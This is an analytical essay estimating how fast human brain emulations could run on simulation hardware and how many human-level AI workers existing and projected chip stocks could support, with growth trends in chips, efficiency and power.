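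Human-scale simulations have so far run much slower than real time. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired an average of 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 times a second, and 119 seconds at 30. The sometimes quoted speed of 1/120 of real time therefore applies only to the highest of these firing rates. However, a straight line through the three results suggests that even a nearly silent brain would have taken about 50 seconds.

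The model was also much simpler than the one in the 20,000-chip example. It used integrate-and-fire neurons and 1-millisecond steps, and it left out learning and the delays between neurons. Each step took at least 65 milliseconds, thousands of times longer than a network round trip, so the delay of individual messages cannot explain the low speed. Lu and colleagues attribute the low speed to memory access and the volume of spikes passing between GPUs. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the same platform, gives the same explanation. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider memory capacity and the connections between chips the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

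The newer LineShine simulation has about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion. It ran at 24 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about 1% of the peak speed of the computers it used. Feng and colleagues report that the main part of each run took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't report how much brain time it simulated, so its speed relative to real time is unknown.

Both human-scale models draw their detailed connections at random from statistics based on brain scans. Feng and colleagues' software can therefore regenerate a synapse from a random seed whenever a spike arrives, instead of storing it. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation could not use this method because no seed could regenerate a particular person's synapses, so it would have to store them all and keep fetching them.

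Simulating neurons in more detail takes far more hardware. In 2025, a team that included researchers from the Allen Institute simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and each neuron had hundreds of compartments. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, simulating one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds. This was faster relative to real time than Lu and colleagues' human brain simulation, but the mouse model had about one ten-thousandth as many neurons and used over 145,000 of Fugaku's computers.

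Only simulations of networks much smaller than a human brain run faster than real time. The standard benchmark is a model that the neuroscientists Potjans and Diesmann published in 2014. It has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, as many as lie under one square millimetre of cortical surface. The first simulations took several minutes to simulate one second of activity. In 2019, researchers ran the model in real time on SpiNNaker, a machine built for simulating neurons. By 2023, a single consumer GPU could run it 3.7 times faster than real time, and a cluster of 35 FPGAs could run it 20 times faster.

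### Specialised hardware

FPGAs do well on this benchmark because they keep data next to the circuits that use it and don't fetch and decode instructions. In *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, Lindqvist and Podobas (2024) ran the whole model on one FPGA, 25% faster than real time. On-chip memory limited the speed.

Extending the 20-fold result to a human brain would be very expensive. If 35 boards can handle 300 million synapses, 170 trillion synapses would need about 20 million boards. Scaling by the number of neurons instead gives about 39 million. Even then, the boards would have to exchange spikes over much longer distances, which would probably slow the emulation.

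Neuromorphic chips, which are designed to imitate networks of neurons, place memory and processing together in many small cores. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, simulated a fruit fly's brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 15 million connections, based on a real wiring diagram. In a test that stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, it ran 19 times faster than real time. Lengthening the simulation's time step from 0.1 to 1 millisecond raised this to 81 times.

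These speeds depended on the brain being almost silent. In the sugar test, only about 0.3% of the neurons were active, and the average firing rate across the whole network was about 0.1 spikes per second. Wang and colleagues then made all the neurons fire at random, still using 0.1-millisecond steps:

| Spikes per neuron per second | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (sugar test) | 19 |
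| 1 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.17 |

At the firing rates of human cortex, about one to five spikes per second, the fly model loses most of its speed advantage over real time. Longer time steps help little at these rates, because delivering spikes takes most of the running time. The model fitted on 12 chips only because its synapses never change. Many connections to a neuron have the same strength, and the chips stored each distinct strength once. If the model could learn, these strengths would diverge and the compression would stop working.

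Ye's FPGA also slows down when the network is busy. With images of handwritten digits as input, it simulated 100 milliseconds of activity in 87 milliseconds on average and never took longer than 93. With an all-white image, it took 108. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes average real-time speed from true real time, in which the simulator handles every spike within its own time step. Ye's system does not meet the stricter standard even with a digit as input, since about 8% of time steps overran in a simulated test. A burst of brain activity could therefore delay the responses of an emulation that controls a body or talks to people.

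The fastest machine, BrainScaleS, replaces step-by-step arithmetic with analogue circuits. Each neuron has its own circuit, whose voltage physically follows the neuron's equations. These circuits respond much faster than cells, so the network runs 10,000 times faster than biology. Senk and colleagues report that one BrainScaleS system, built on a whole silicon wafer, can fit only a scaled-down version of the 77,000-neuron benchmark. A human brain has over a million times as many neurons as the full benchmark, so it would need more than a million wafers. At 10,000 times biological speed, a biological delay of 1.5 milliseconds lasts 150 nanoseconds, less than a third of the time a message takes on a modern data-centre network, so the wafers would need much faster connections.

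| Network | Neurons | Hardware | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 14,012 GPUs | 1/65 to 1/119 |
| Mouse cortex (GeekWire) | 9 million | Fugaku supercomputer | 1/32 or faster |
| Fly nervous system (Ye) | 166,700 | 1 FPGA | 1.15 on average |
| Fly brain (Wang and colleagues) | 140,000 | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 1/6 to 19 |
| Cortex benchmark (Senk and colleagues) | 77,000 | 1 GPU | 3.7 |
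| Cortex benchmark (Senk and colleagues) | 77,000 | 35 FPGAs | 20 |
| Scaled-down benchmark (Senk and colleagues) | under 77,000 | BrainScaleS | 10,000 |

### Hanson's case for much faster emulations

Hanson expects far higher speeds. In *The Age of Em*, emulations can run at anything from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, and the typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster. Cost is roughly proportional to speed over this range, so a subjective hour costs about the same at any of these speeds. Hanson argues that such speeds are possible because the brain is highly parallel and made of slow parts, so a designer could divide its work among many faster ones. He expects signal delays, heat and the size of bodies to eventually limit the speed.

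The measurements support the claim about parallelism. Feng and colleagues' whole-brain model speeds up almost in proportion to the hardware, and BrainScaleS shows that electronic neurons can run 10,000 times faster than biological ones. But no machine combines the whole-brain model's size with BrainScaleS's speed. On GPUs, speed is proportional to hardware over a much narrower range than Hanson's. Slowing the emulation below about real time doesn't reduce the number of chips needed to hold its data, and near ten times real time, fixed overheads limit further speedup.

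Signal delay doesn't rule out a thousandfold speed-up. If the LineShine model uses the usual steps of 0.1 milliseconds, its average delay of 76 steps is 7.6 milliseconds, which would shrink to 7.6 microseconds. In that time a signal can make about seven network hops, and light travels more than 2 kilometres. Chips would also have to complete each step in 0.1 microseconds, which GPUs cannot do, and closely connected neurons would have to sit on the same chip or wafer. At a million times real time, the delay would be 7.6 nanoseconds. Light travels only 2.3 metres in that time, so the whole machine would have to be about that size.

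Heat is a more serious problem. BrainScaleS uses about 12 nanojoules per synaptic event. The human brain's 170 trillion synapses would produce 1.7 × 10^14 events per second at one spike per neuron per second:

- In real time: 2 megawatts
- At 1,000 times real time: 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors
- At 1,000,000 times real time: 2 terawatts

A subjective hour takes 2 megawatt-hours at each of these speeds, so energy use fits Hanson's proportional rule. These figures are probably too low, since the 12 nanojoules come from a small network with no long-distance traffic. A site with its own power stations could supply 2 gigawatts, but nobody could cool a machine that gave off 2 terawatts within a couple of metres. Even a machine as efficient as the brain, which runs on 20 watts, would give off 20 megawatts in that space at a million times the brain's speed. The top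 of Hanson's range therefore requires far better efficiency and cooling than researchers have measured.

Hanson argues that a fast mind needs a small body. Shorter limbs can swing more quickly, so a body about 2 millimetres tall would feel natural to an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human. The emulation's hardware would not fit inside, so it would have to control the body remotely. A human reaction time of a tenth of a second would shrink to a tenth of a millisecond, and the hardware would have to be within 15 kilometres of the body for light to make the round trip in that time. Researchers cannot test this part of the argument with brain simulations, and it doesn't apply to emulations that do office work in a virtual environment.

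A thousandfold speed-up depends on chips that nobody has built at the necessary scale. Senk and colleagues consider 100 times real time plausible for the cortex benchmark if the best FPGA and SpiNNaker designs move to newer manufacturing processes. They expect it to be difficult to exceed ten times real time with ordinary CPUs and GPUs. The benchmark has 77,000 neurons with fixed synapses, and they expect learning to slow simulations down.

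Custom chips could be faster than FPGAs, but Lindqvist and Podobas point out that their circuits are permanent, while FPGAs can be reconfigured when researchers change their neuron or synapse model. They also estimate that developing a custom chip is too expensive unless the manufacturer makes tens of millions. A single human emulation might need that many, so demand may be high enough. The greater risk is ordering the chips before anyone knows which biological details an emulation has to include.

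## How many human-level AI workers a stock of chips can run

It is easier to estimate how much computation an AI worker needs than how much a human emulation needs, because AI systems already do some human work and their developers publish figures on tokens, prices and speed. Still, estimates of how many workers one company's chips could run range from about a hundred thousand to hundreds of millions. The estimates differ mainly because forecasters disagree about how much computation an hour of human work takes, though they roughly agree on the number of chips.

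### Counting tokens

Epoch AI got its estimate of 7 million AI workers for OpenAI in October 2025 by dividing the tokens OpenAI's models produced each day by the tokens one worker would need each day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first started from hardware. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 480,000 of them for inference. At realistic utilisation, those 480,000 perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, so they could produce between 17 and 100 trillion tokens at GPT-5's 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. The second started from the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT sent each day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for outside software that calls the models through OpenAI's API, the total is 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

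The number of tokens per worker is much less certain. Epoch AI assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 8.4 tokens a second, which is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 80 million workers. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. A second estimate uses software tasks that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had timed people doing. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. A workday would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers.

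Epoch AI mixed the two approaches to get its median of 7 million AI workers and its 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. The median implies that each worker uses about 2.7 million tokens per workday (19 trillion divided by 7 million), or 11 times as many as a person thinks.

Token counts are a poor measure of useful work. Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. At 2.7 million tokens per workday, that would be the output of 40 million workers, but the total covers all of Google's consumer and developer products, including AI answers in its search engine. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued in 2025 that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and grow faster than usage.

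The estimate also depends on whether the token count includes the tokens a model reads. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, quotes a paper on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. In an average eight-hour run, the agents read about 29 million tokens and wrote about 499,000. The 19 trillion tokens would cover 38 million such runs a day if all of them were written, but only about 640,000 if they included reading in the same proportion. Reading is cheaper than writing, especially when the text is cached. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the price page for the company's most capable model line, lists $50 per million tokens written, $10 per million read and $1 per million reread from a cache.

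### Dividing by the brain

The brain method divides the same 10^25 FLOP a day by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, which gives about 116,000 brains running around the clock. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 116,000 is about 60. The 7 million figure counts eight-hour workdays, and counting the brains' output the same way reduces the ratio to about 20.

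In Epoch AI's median estimate, an AI worker uses about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s while working, a twentieth of the usual figure for a brain. Some of the difference may be real efficiency, since a brain also has to see, move and keep a body alive while it works. But the token method also counts systems that lack some human abilities. If a model needed 20 times as much computation per workday to do everything a professional can, the two methods would agree.

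The brain method's weakness is that its figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is unrelated to how any existing model works. The method is most useful for systems that nobody has built yet. Where developers have measured how many tokens a task takes, those measurements are better evidence.

### Reusing the training cluster

Earlier forecasters had little data on usage, so they started from training. A company that has just trained a model owns or rents a large cluster of chips, and it can use the same cluster to run copies. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied this to GPT-4 in 2023:

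- Training: 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s
- Running: 10^12 FLOP per token, so 3 million tokens per second
- Population: 300,000 copies, at 10 tokens per second each

The size of the model turns out not to matter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, and running the model takes about 2 per parameter for each token it produces. For a model with P parameters, trained on D tokens in T seconds, whose copies each produce r tokens per second:

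**N = (6PD / T) / (2Pr) = 3D / (T × r)**

With 10 trillion training tokens, 115 days and 10 tokens per second, the formula gives Davidson's figure of 300,000. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the previous model. The parameter count, P, cancels out of the formula, so only the extra data raises the population, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

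The formula assumes that chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it, which they usually don't. It also leaves out every chip outside the training cluster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D. It also estimates that in 2024 most of the company's R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

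Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave higher numbers in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected companies to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents soon after the first AGI, and to run them at more than ten times human speed not long after. He assumed that the cost per token would stay flat as models improved, as it roughly had between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. GPT-5 later used 17 to 170 times that many tokens on METR's one-hour tasks. At that rate, the same hardware would support only 0.6 to 6 million workers.

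Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the cluster used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on existing models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Millions of instances at those speeds would do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people, but only if the cluster can run them all that fast at once.

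These forecasts differ mainly in how much computation they expect a token to take. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical AGI that arrives in 2030, using inputs from late 2024. Epoch AI projected then that a training run of 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible in 2030. Finishing that run in 100 days would take a cluster running at 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Each AGI produces 5.3 tokens per second, about the speed at which people read.

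| Assumption about running costs | FLOP per token | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per token grows as fast as training compute has since GPT-4 | 3 × 10^16 | 130,000 |
| Each AGI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, like a brain | 2 × 10^14 | 22 million |
| Model is 100 times the size of GPT-4, on 100 million H100s | 4 × 10^14 (at peak speed) | 50 million |
| Cost per token stays at its 2024 level | 3 × 10^11 | 15 billion |

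The results span five orders of magnitude for roughly the same hardware. If an AGI needed more tokens than a person to do the same work, the figures in the token-based rows would fall further. If it needed 1,000 times as many, the first row would fall to 130 and the last to 15 million.

So far, computation per token has stayed closer to flat than to the first row. Industry estimates put GPT-4 at about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token if a tenth of its parameters were active, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. Computation per token may now be rising, since GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens is five times GPT-5's. But much of the extra computation since 2024 has gone into producing more tokens per task, which Aschenbrenner's and Davidson's benchmarks did not allow for.

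### Copies and speeds in AI 2027

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) makes the most detailed projection of this kind. It supplements AI 2027, a scenario in which AI quickly automates AI research. In its projection, the leading company has 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and uses 6% of them to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second. Dean calculated the number of copies from memory bandwidth and assumed that the company would mostly use chips designed for inference.

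Six per cent of the company's compute is about a million H100-equivalents, or one per copy. Each would produce about 670 tokens per second. Epoch AI's 2025 figures imply about 460 tokens per second for each of OpenAI's inference chips. Dean's throughput is about 1.5 times as high, which seems reasonable for specialised hardware.

The bolder assumption is about the value of each token. Dean equates a million copies at 50 times human speed with 50 million human-speed thinkers, or 150 million people working eight-hour days. If a human workday took 2.7 million tokens, the same output would equal that of about 21 million workers. Dean said this part of the forecast depends far more on the scenario's rapid progress than the hardware projections do. Those projections have held up well so far. They put the world's stock at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the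 AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's share at around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million.

### Working back from prices and chips

caseymilkweed avoids the question of what a token is worth by using prices. In METR's tests, about $80 of model use did the work of 13 human hours, or roughly $6 per hour of labour. That was about half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud, so half an H100-hour buys one hour of expert work. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had supplied by the end of 2024 could then do 8 million hours of work every hour.

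The estimate depends heavily on the rental price of a chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts one-year H100 rentals in 2024 in the low $2s per hour. At $2, the same $6 buys three H100-hours, and the worldwide estimate falls from 8 million workers to 1.3 million. Developers charge more for tokens than the hardware costs them, and correcting for that markup would raise the estimate.

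*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from early 2026, estimates that the world's GPUs could support 6.8 million digital employees. It assumes that each employee generates 100 tokens per second throughout a 40-hour week. A server with eight GPUs can generate 3,000 tokens per second, but operators keep half of that capacity in reserve for busy periods, so each server supports 15 employees. The post assumes 6 million GPUs worldwide, with 60% running models.

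A hundred tokens per second for eight hours is 2.9 million tokens, almost the same as the 2.7 million implied by Epoch AI's estimate. Yet the post finds slightly fewer workers in the entire world than Epoch AI found at OpenAI alone, partly because Epoch AI counts over three times as many chips and gets about 2.4 times as many tokens from each. The post also assumes that each employee works 40 hours a week and that no one else uses the server the rest of the time, whereas Epoch AI in effect runs three shifts a day. Adopting all three of Epoch AI's assumptions would raise the post's estimate from 6.8 million workers to about 165 million.

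The post checks its result in two other ways. Dividing the industry's $90 billion of annual revenue by the price of a month's tokens gives 5 to 11 million employees. This measures how much AI work customers were buying, so it is weak evidence of how much the chips could do. Dividing 10 gigawatts of electricity by 650 watts per employee gives about 15 million.

### Which work the workers can do

All the token-based counts measure c on tasks that models can finish. METR's figure of 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of work comes from software tasks that are easy to specify and score. If a model cannot do a task with any number of tokens, then no stock of chips can run even one AI worker for that task. The 7 million AI workers therefore could not have replaced 7 million employees, whose jobs include both kinds of task.

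Even among tasks that AI can do, the amount of human work a given amount of compute can replace varies. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need to think it through. Compute replaces much less human work when the task involves clicking through ordinary desktop software. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* cites a test in which the best agent of early 2026 succeeded about as often as people, at 72.7% against 72.4%, but research on the same set of tasks found that agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. The post estimates that a digital employee produces 10 to 100 times as much as a person for code and documents, but no more than a person for desktop tasks.

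Three technical factors also lower the count:

Models do better on hard problems when they write out more intermediate steps, which uses more tokens per task. A company that improves its models this way gets more capable workers but can run fewer of them on the same chips. Token use per task can also fall. APIYI, a provider of access to AI models, cites OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6 Astra uses about 70% fewer tokens than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on equivalent tasks. Each token costs 2.5 times as much, so the cost per task falls by only about a quarter.

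**Memory for long contexts.** To write each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored record of the current conversation. It can read the parameters once for many workers, but it has to read each worker's record separately. If the record takes 100 kilobytes per token, a worker with 272,000 tokens of documents and notes would fill 27 gigabytes, a third of an H100's memory. Reading that much takes 9 milliseconds, so one H100 could write at most about 110 tokens per second for such workers, a quarter of the average that Epoch AI's figures imply. OpenAI also charges more for long prompts. When a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, reading costs twice as much and writing 1.5 times as much. A worker that remembers months of work would therefore be more expensive to run than one that starts afresh on every task.

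480,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day at full rated speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's figure of 10^25 is only 12% of that. Utilisation is low because the arithmetic circuits are waiting for data most of the time, and some chips stand idle when demand is low. Better software could raise utilisation, so the same chips might eventually support several times as many workers.

### How fast one AI worker thinks

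A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it, so its speed in tokens per second limits how quickly it can work through a chain of reasoning. The table compares the speeds of recent models with human thought at 8.4 tokens per second. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* gives the median speed on live traffic. The highest speeds come from specialised chips, and most of these are the maximum speeds the chips' suppliers advertise.

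| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thought |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 68 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 170 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 300 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 89 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | about 120 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq chips | up to 3,431 | about 400 |

The figures for Claude and Codex-Spark, a coding model, come from *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026). Codex-Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast run on Cerebras chips the size of a dinner plate. Writing for Cerebras, Er reports that the faster Sol loses no quality (*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, 2026). The Groq speed comes from *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) and is for a small model, with 31 billion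 parameters, that is far less capable than the leading ones.

Models work more slowly than these multiples suggest, because they use more tokens than people do. At 84 tokens per second, the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 needed for an hour of human work would take between 20 minutes and 3.3 hours, which ranges from three times as fast as a person to about a third as fast. At 750 tokens per second, they would take 2 to 22 minutes. Models also have to wait for programs to run and pages to load. APIYI reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the average time for complex tasks fell from about 75 minutes to 40 with GPT-6 Astra. If this is the same comparison in which token use fell by 70%, time fell by much less than token use did.

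In the population formula, total labour does not depend on speed, but beyond some point, running language models faster reduces the total labour a stock of chips can do. Chips are most efficient when they serve many users together, because they read the parameters once for the whole group. Serving fewer users at a time gives each one faster output but wastes capacity. GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast service is up to eight times as fast as the standard one and costs six times as much per token, according to 赛博禅心's report on OpenAI's developer conference, *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). If the price reflects the hardware used, a cluster switched entirely to Ultrafast would do a sixth of the work, with one forty-eighth as many copies running at eight times the speed. OpenAI may also be charging extra because fast chips are scarce. Dean's million copies at 50 times human speed would avoid this loss of labour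 only if inference chips become much better at combining speed with volume.

### The count for late 2026

Epoch AI's calculation needs new inputs because OpenAI has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its stock also triples, it will end 2026 with about 5.2 million H100-equivalents. Half of those, 2.6 million, would be available for inference, 5.4 times as many as in Epoch AI's first estimate. At the same output per chip, they would produce about 103 trillion tokens a day.

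Usage figures suggest a lower number. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026) reports 1.2 billion users, compared with over 800 million weekly users a year earlier. If messages grew in proportion to users, ChatGPT now handles about 6 billion messages a day, or 24 trillion tokens. Panto reports that the API was processing 15 billion tokens per minute in 2026, up from the 6 billion that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* reported in October 2025. That adds about 22 trillion tokens a day, for a total of 46 trillion.

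| | October 2025 | Late 2026, from hardware | Late 2026, from usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 19 trillion | 103 trillion | 46 trillion |
| Workers at 240,000 tokens per day | 79 million | 430 million | 190 million |
| Workers at 0.8 million | 24 million | 130 million | 57 million |
| Workers at 2.7 million (implied by the median) | 7 million | 38 million | 17 million |
| Workers at 8 million | 2.4 million | 13 million | 6 million |

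A central estimate of 17 to 38 million workers is therefore reasonable, with an uncertainty at least as wide as Epoch AI's original interval. The brain method implies that the same hardware could run about 630,000 brains, equivalent to 1.9 million people working eight-hour days.

The hardware column assumes that a workday takes as much computation as it did with GPT-5. If GPT-6 Astra's price is five times GPT-5's because it uses five times the computation per token, and it needs 70% fewer tokens, each workday takes 1.5 times as much computation and the estimate falls from 38 million workers to 25 million. The usage column may be too high, because API totals probably include the tokens that models read. If a workday takes the 29.5 million tokens that RE-Bench agents read and wrote in eight hours, the API traffic would amount to only about 730,000 workers.

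Token spending at OpenAI gives a rough check on the 2.7 million figure. The company's researchers spend around $600 a day on tokens, and some spend over $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. If the same people account for the 3.1 agent workdays per human workday that OpenAI logged in mid-August, an agent workday costs about $190. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price, that buys at most 3.9 million written tokens, and fewer after paying for the tokens the agent reads. This is well above the 240,000 tokens for human thought and near the middle of the range from METR's tasks.

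The five developers that Epoch AI tracks had a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all five had used half of their chips for inference and matched OpenAI's October 2025 efficiency, they could have run about 45 million AI workers. Using all of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would have raised this to about 290 million, compared with roughly 1 billion human knowledge workers, but would have left no chips for training new models.

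## How fast hardware and efficiency are growing

OpenAI could run several times as many AI workers in late 2026 as a year earlier, mainly because it had more chips. Hardware is the best-measured term in the growth formula, and it matters for both emulations and AI systems. Worldwide sales of AI computing capacity are growing about 2.5-fold a year. The amount of computation each mind needs is also changing, but forecasters know much less about how fast. For the most capable AI workers, that amount may be rising.

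### The stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. Some of these chips had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) allows one or two quarters between sale and use, which leaves 12 to 16 million in operation.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, 2026) estimates that the AI computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that this apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

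Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total installed stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The stock grew faster than sales because, after the surge of 2023, each year's sales were large compared with the small stock already installed. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

The table projects the stock on that assumption. It starts from the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that the five largest suppliers sold in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. It ignores retired chips.

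| Quarter | Sold in the quarter (millions) | Total sold (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.7 | 26 |
| Q2 2026 | 7.1 | 33 |
| Q3 2026 | 9.0 | 42 |
| Q4 2026 | 11.3 | 53 |

With the same delay between sale and use, 33 to 42 million H100-equivalents would be running at the end of 2026. Google's chips allow a partial check. Google's sales in Voronoi's figures were 0.98 million, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. This implies growth of about 2.6-fold a year. But Broadcom's shipments doubled in that quarter, so the same check three months earlier would have suggested almost no growth.

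The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Together they had between 40 and 50% of the chips in operation. Other companies used the rest for purposes such as smaller language models, image generation and recommending posts and advertisements.

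OpenAI's stock of compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept quadrupling their stocks each year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their combined share would grow 1.6-fold a year, from 20% at the end of 2025 to 100% in 2029. Epoch AI assumes the world's stock triples each year and gets a combined share of about 80% after five years. The two companies will therefore have to slow to the world's pace within a few years, unless they can speed up chip production. Fourfold annual growth is a reasonable assumption when forecasting one company's compute in 2027, but not in the 2030s.

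### Performance per dollar and per watt

Buyers get more computing capacity each year because they spend more and because each dollar buys more. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Most of the improvement came after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Before then, it rose only 6% a year.

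In the same data, buyers spent about $120 billion (in 2025 dollars) on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, 1.63 times as much. The average dollar bought 1.91 times as much performance, so the total capacity bought rose 3.1-fold. If performance per dollar improves at its longer-run rate of 49% a year, spending has to grow by almost 70% a year for the capacity bought to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year.

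Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. Stronger competition could therefore lower chip prices for a while without any technical progress.

Energy efficiency is improving more slowly than performance per dollar. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, performs 2.53 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. By Epoch AI's figures, it draws 1,833 watts including its share of the server, against 1,275 for an H100, so it delivers about 1.8 times as much compute per watt. Compute per watt across OpenAI's whole fleet rose by a similar amount over two years, or 34% a year, with about 17 times the compute on 9.5 times the power.

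The latest generation of chips brought a larger saving for an emulation that needs them mainly for their memory. Holding 3.5 petabytes takes 44,000 H100s, which draw 56 megawatts, or about 12,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, which draw 24 megawatts.

### What limits the supply

An AI chip combines advanced logic circuits with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers join the two on a single base, a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and of the main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced logic. Chipmakers could divert more logic production from phones and computers to AI, but they have almost no HBM or packaging left to divert, so further growth depends on new or converted production lines. Emulations need a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic they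 do, so they would compete for HBM, one of the scarcest parts.

Electricity is the next constraint. At OpenAI's ratio of compute to power, 20 million H100-equivalents draw about 22 gigawatts, excluding cooling. If the stock grows 2.65-fold and efficiency improves by 34% a year, as in the table above, power demand doubles each year. It would pass 700 gigawatts by the end of 2030, while the United States consumes a little under 500 on average. Growth in chips will almost certainly slow before then. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity among the domestic constraints that threaten the American lead in data centres. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

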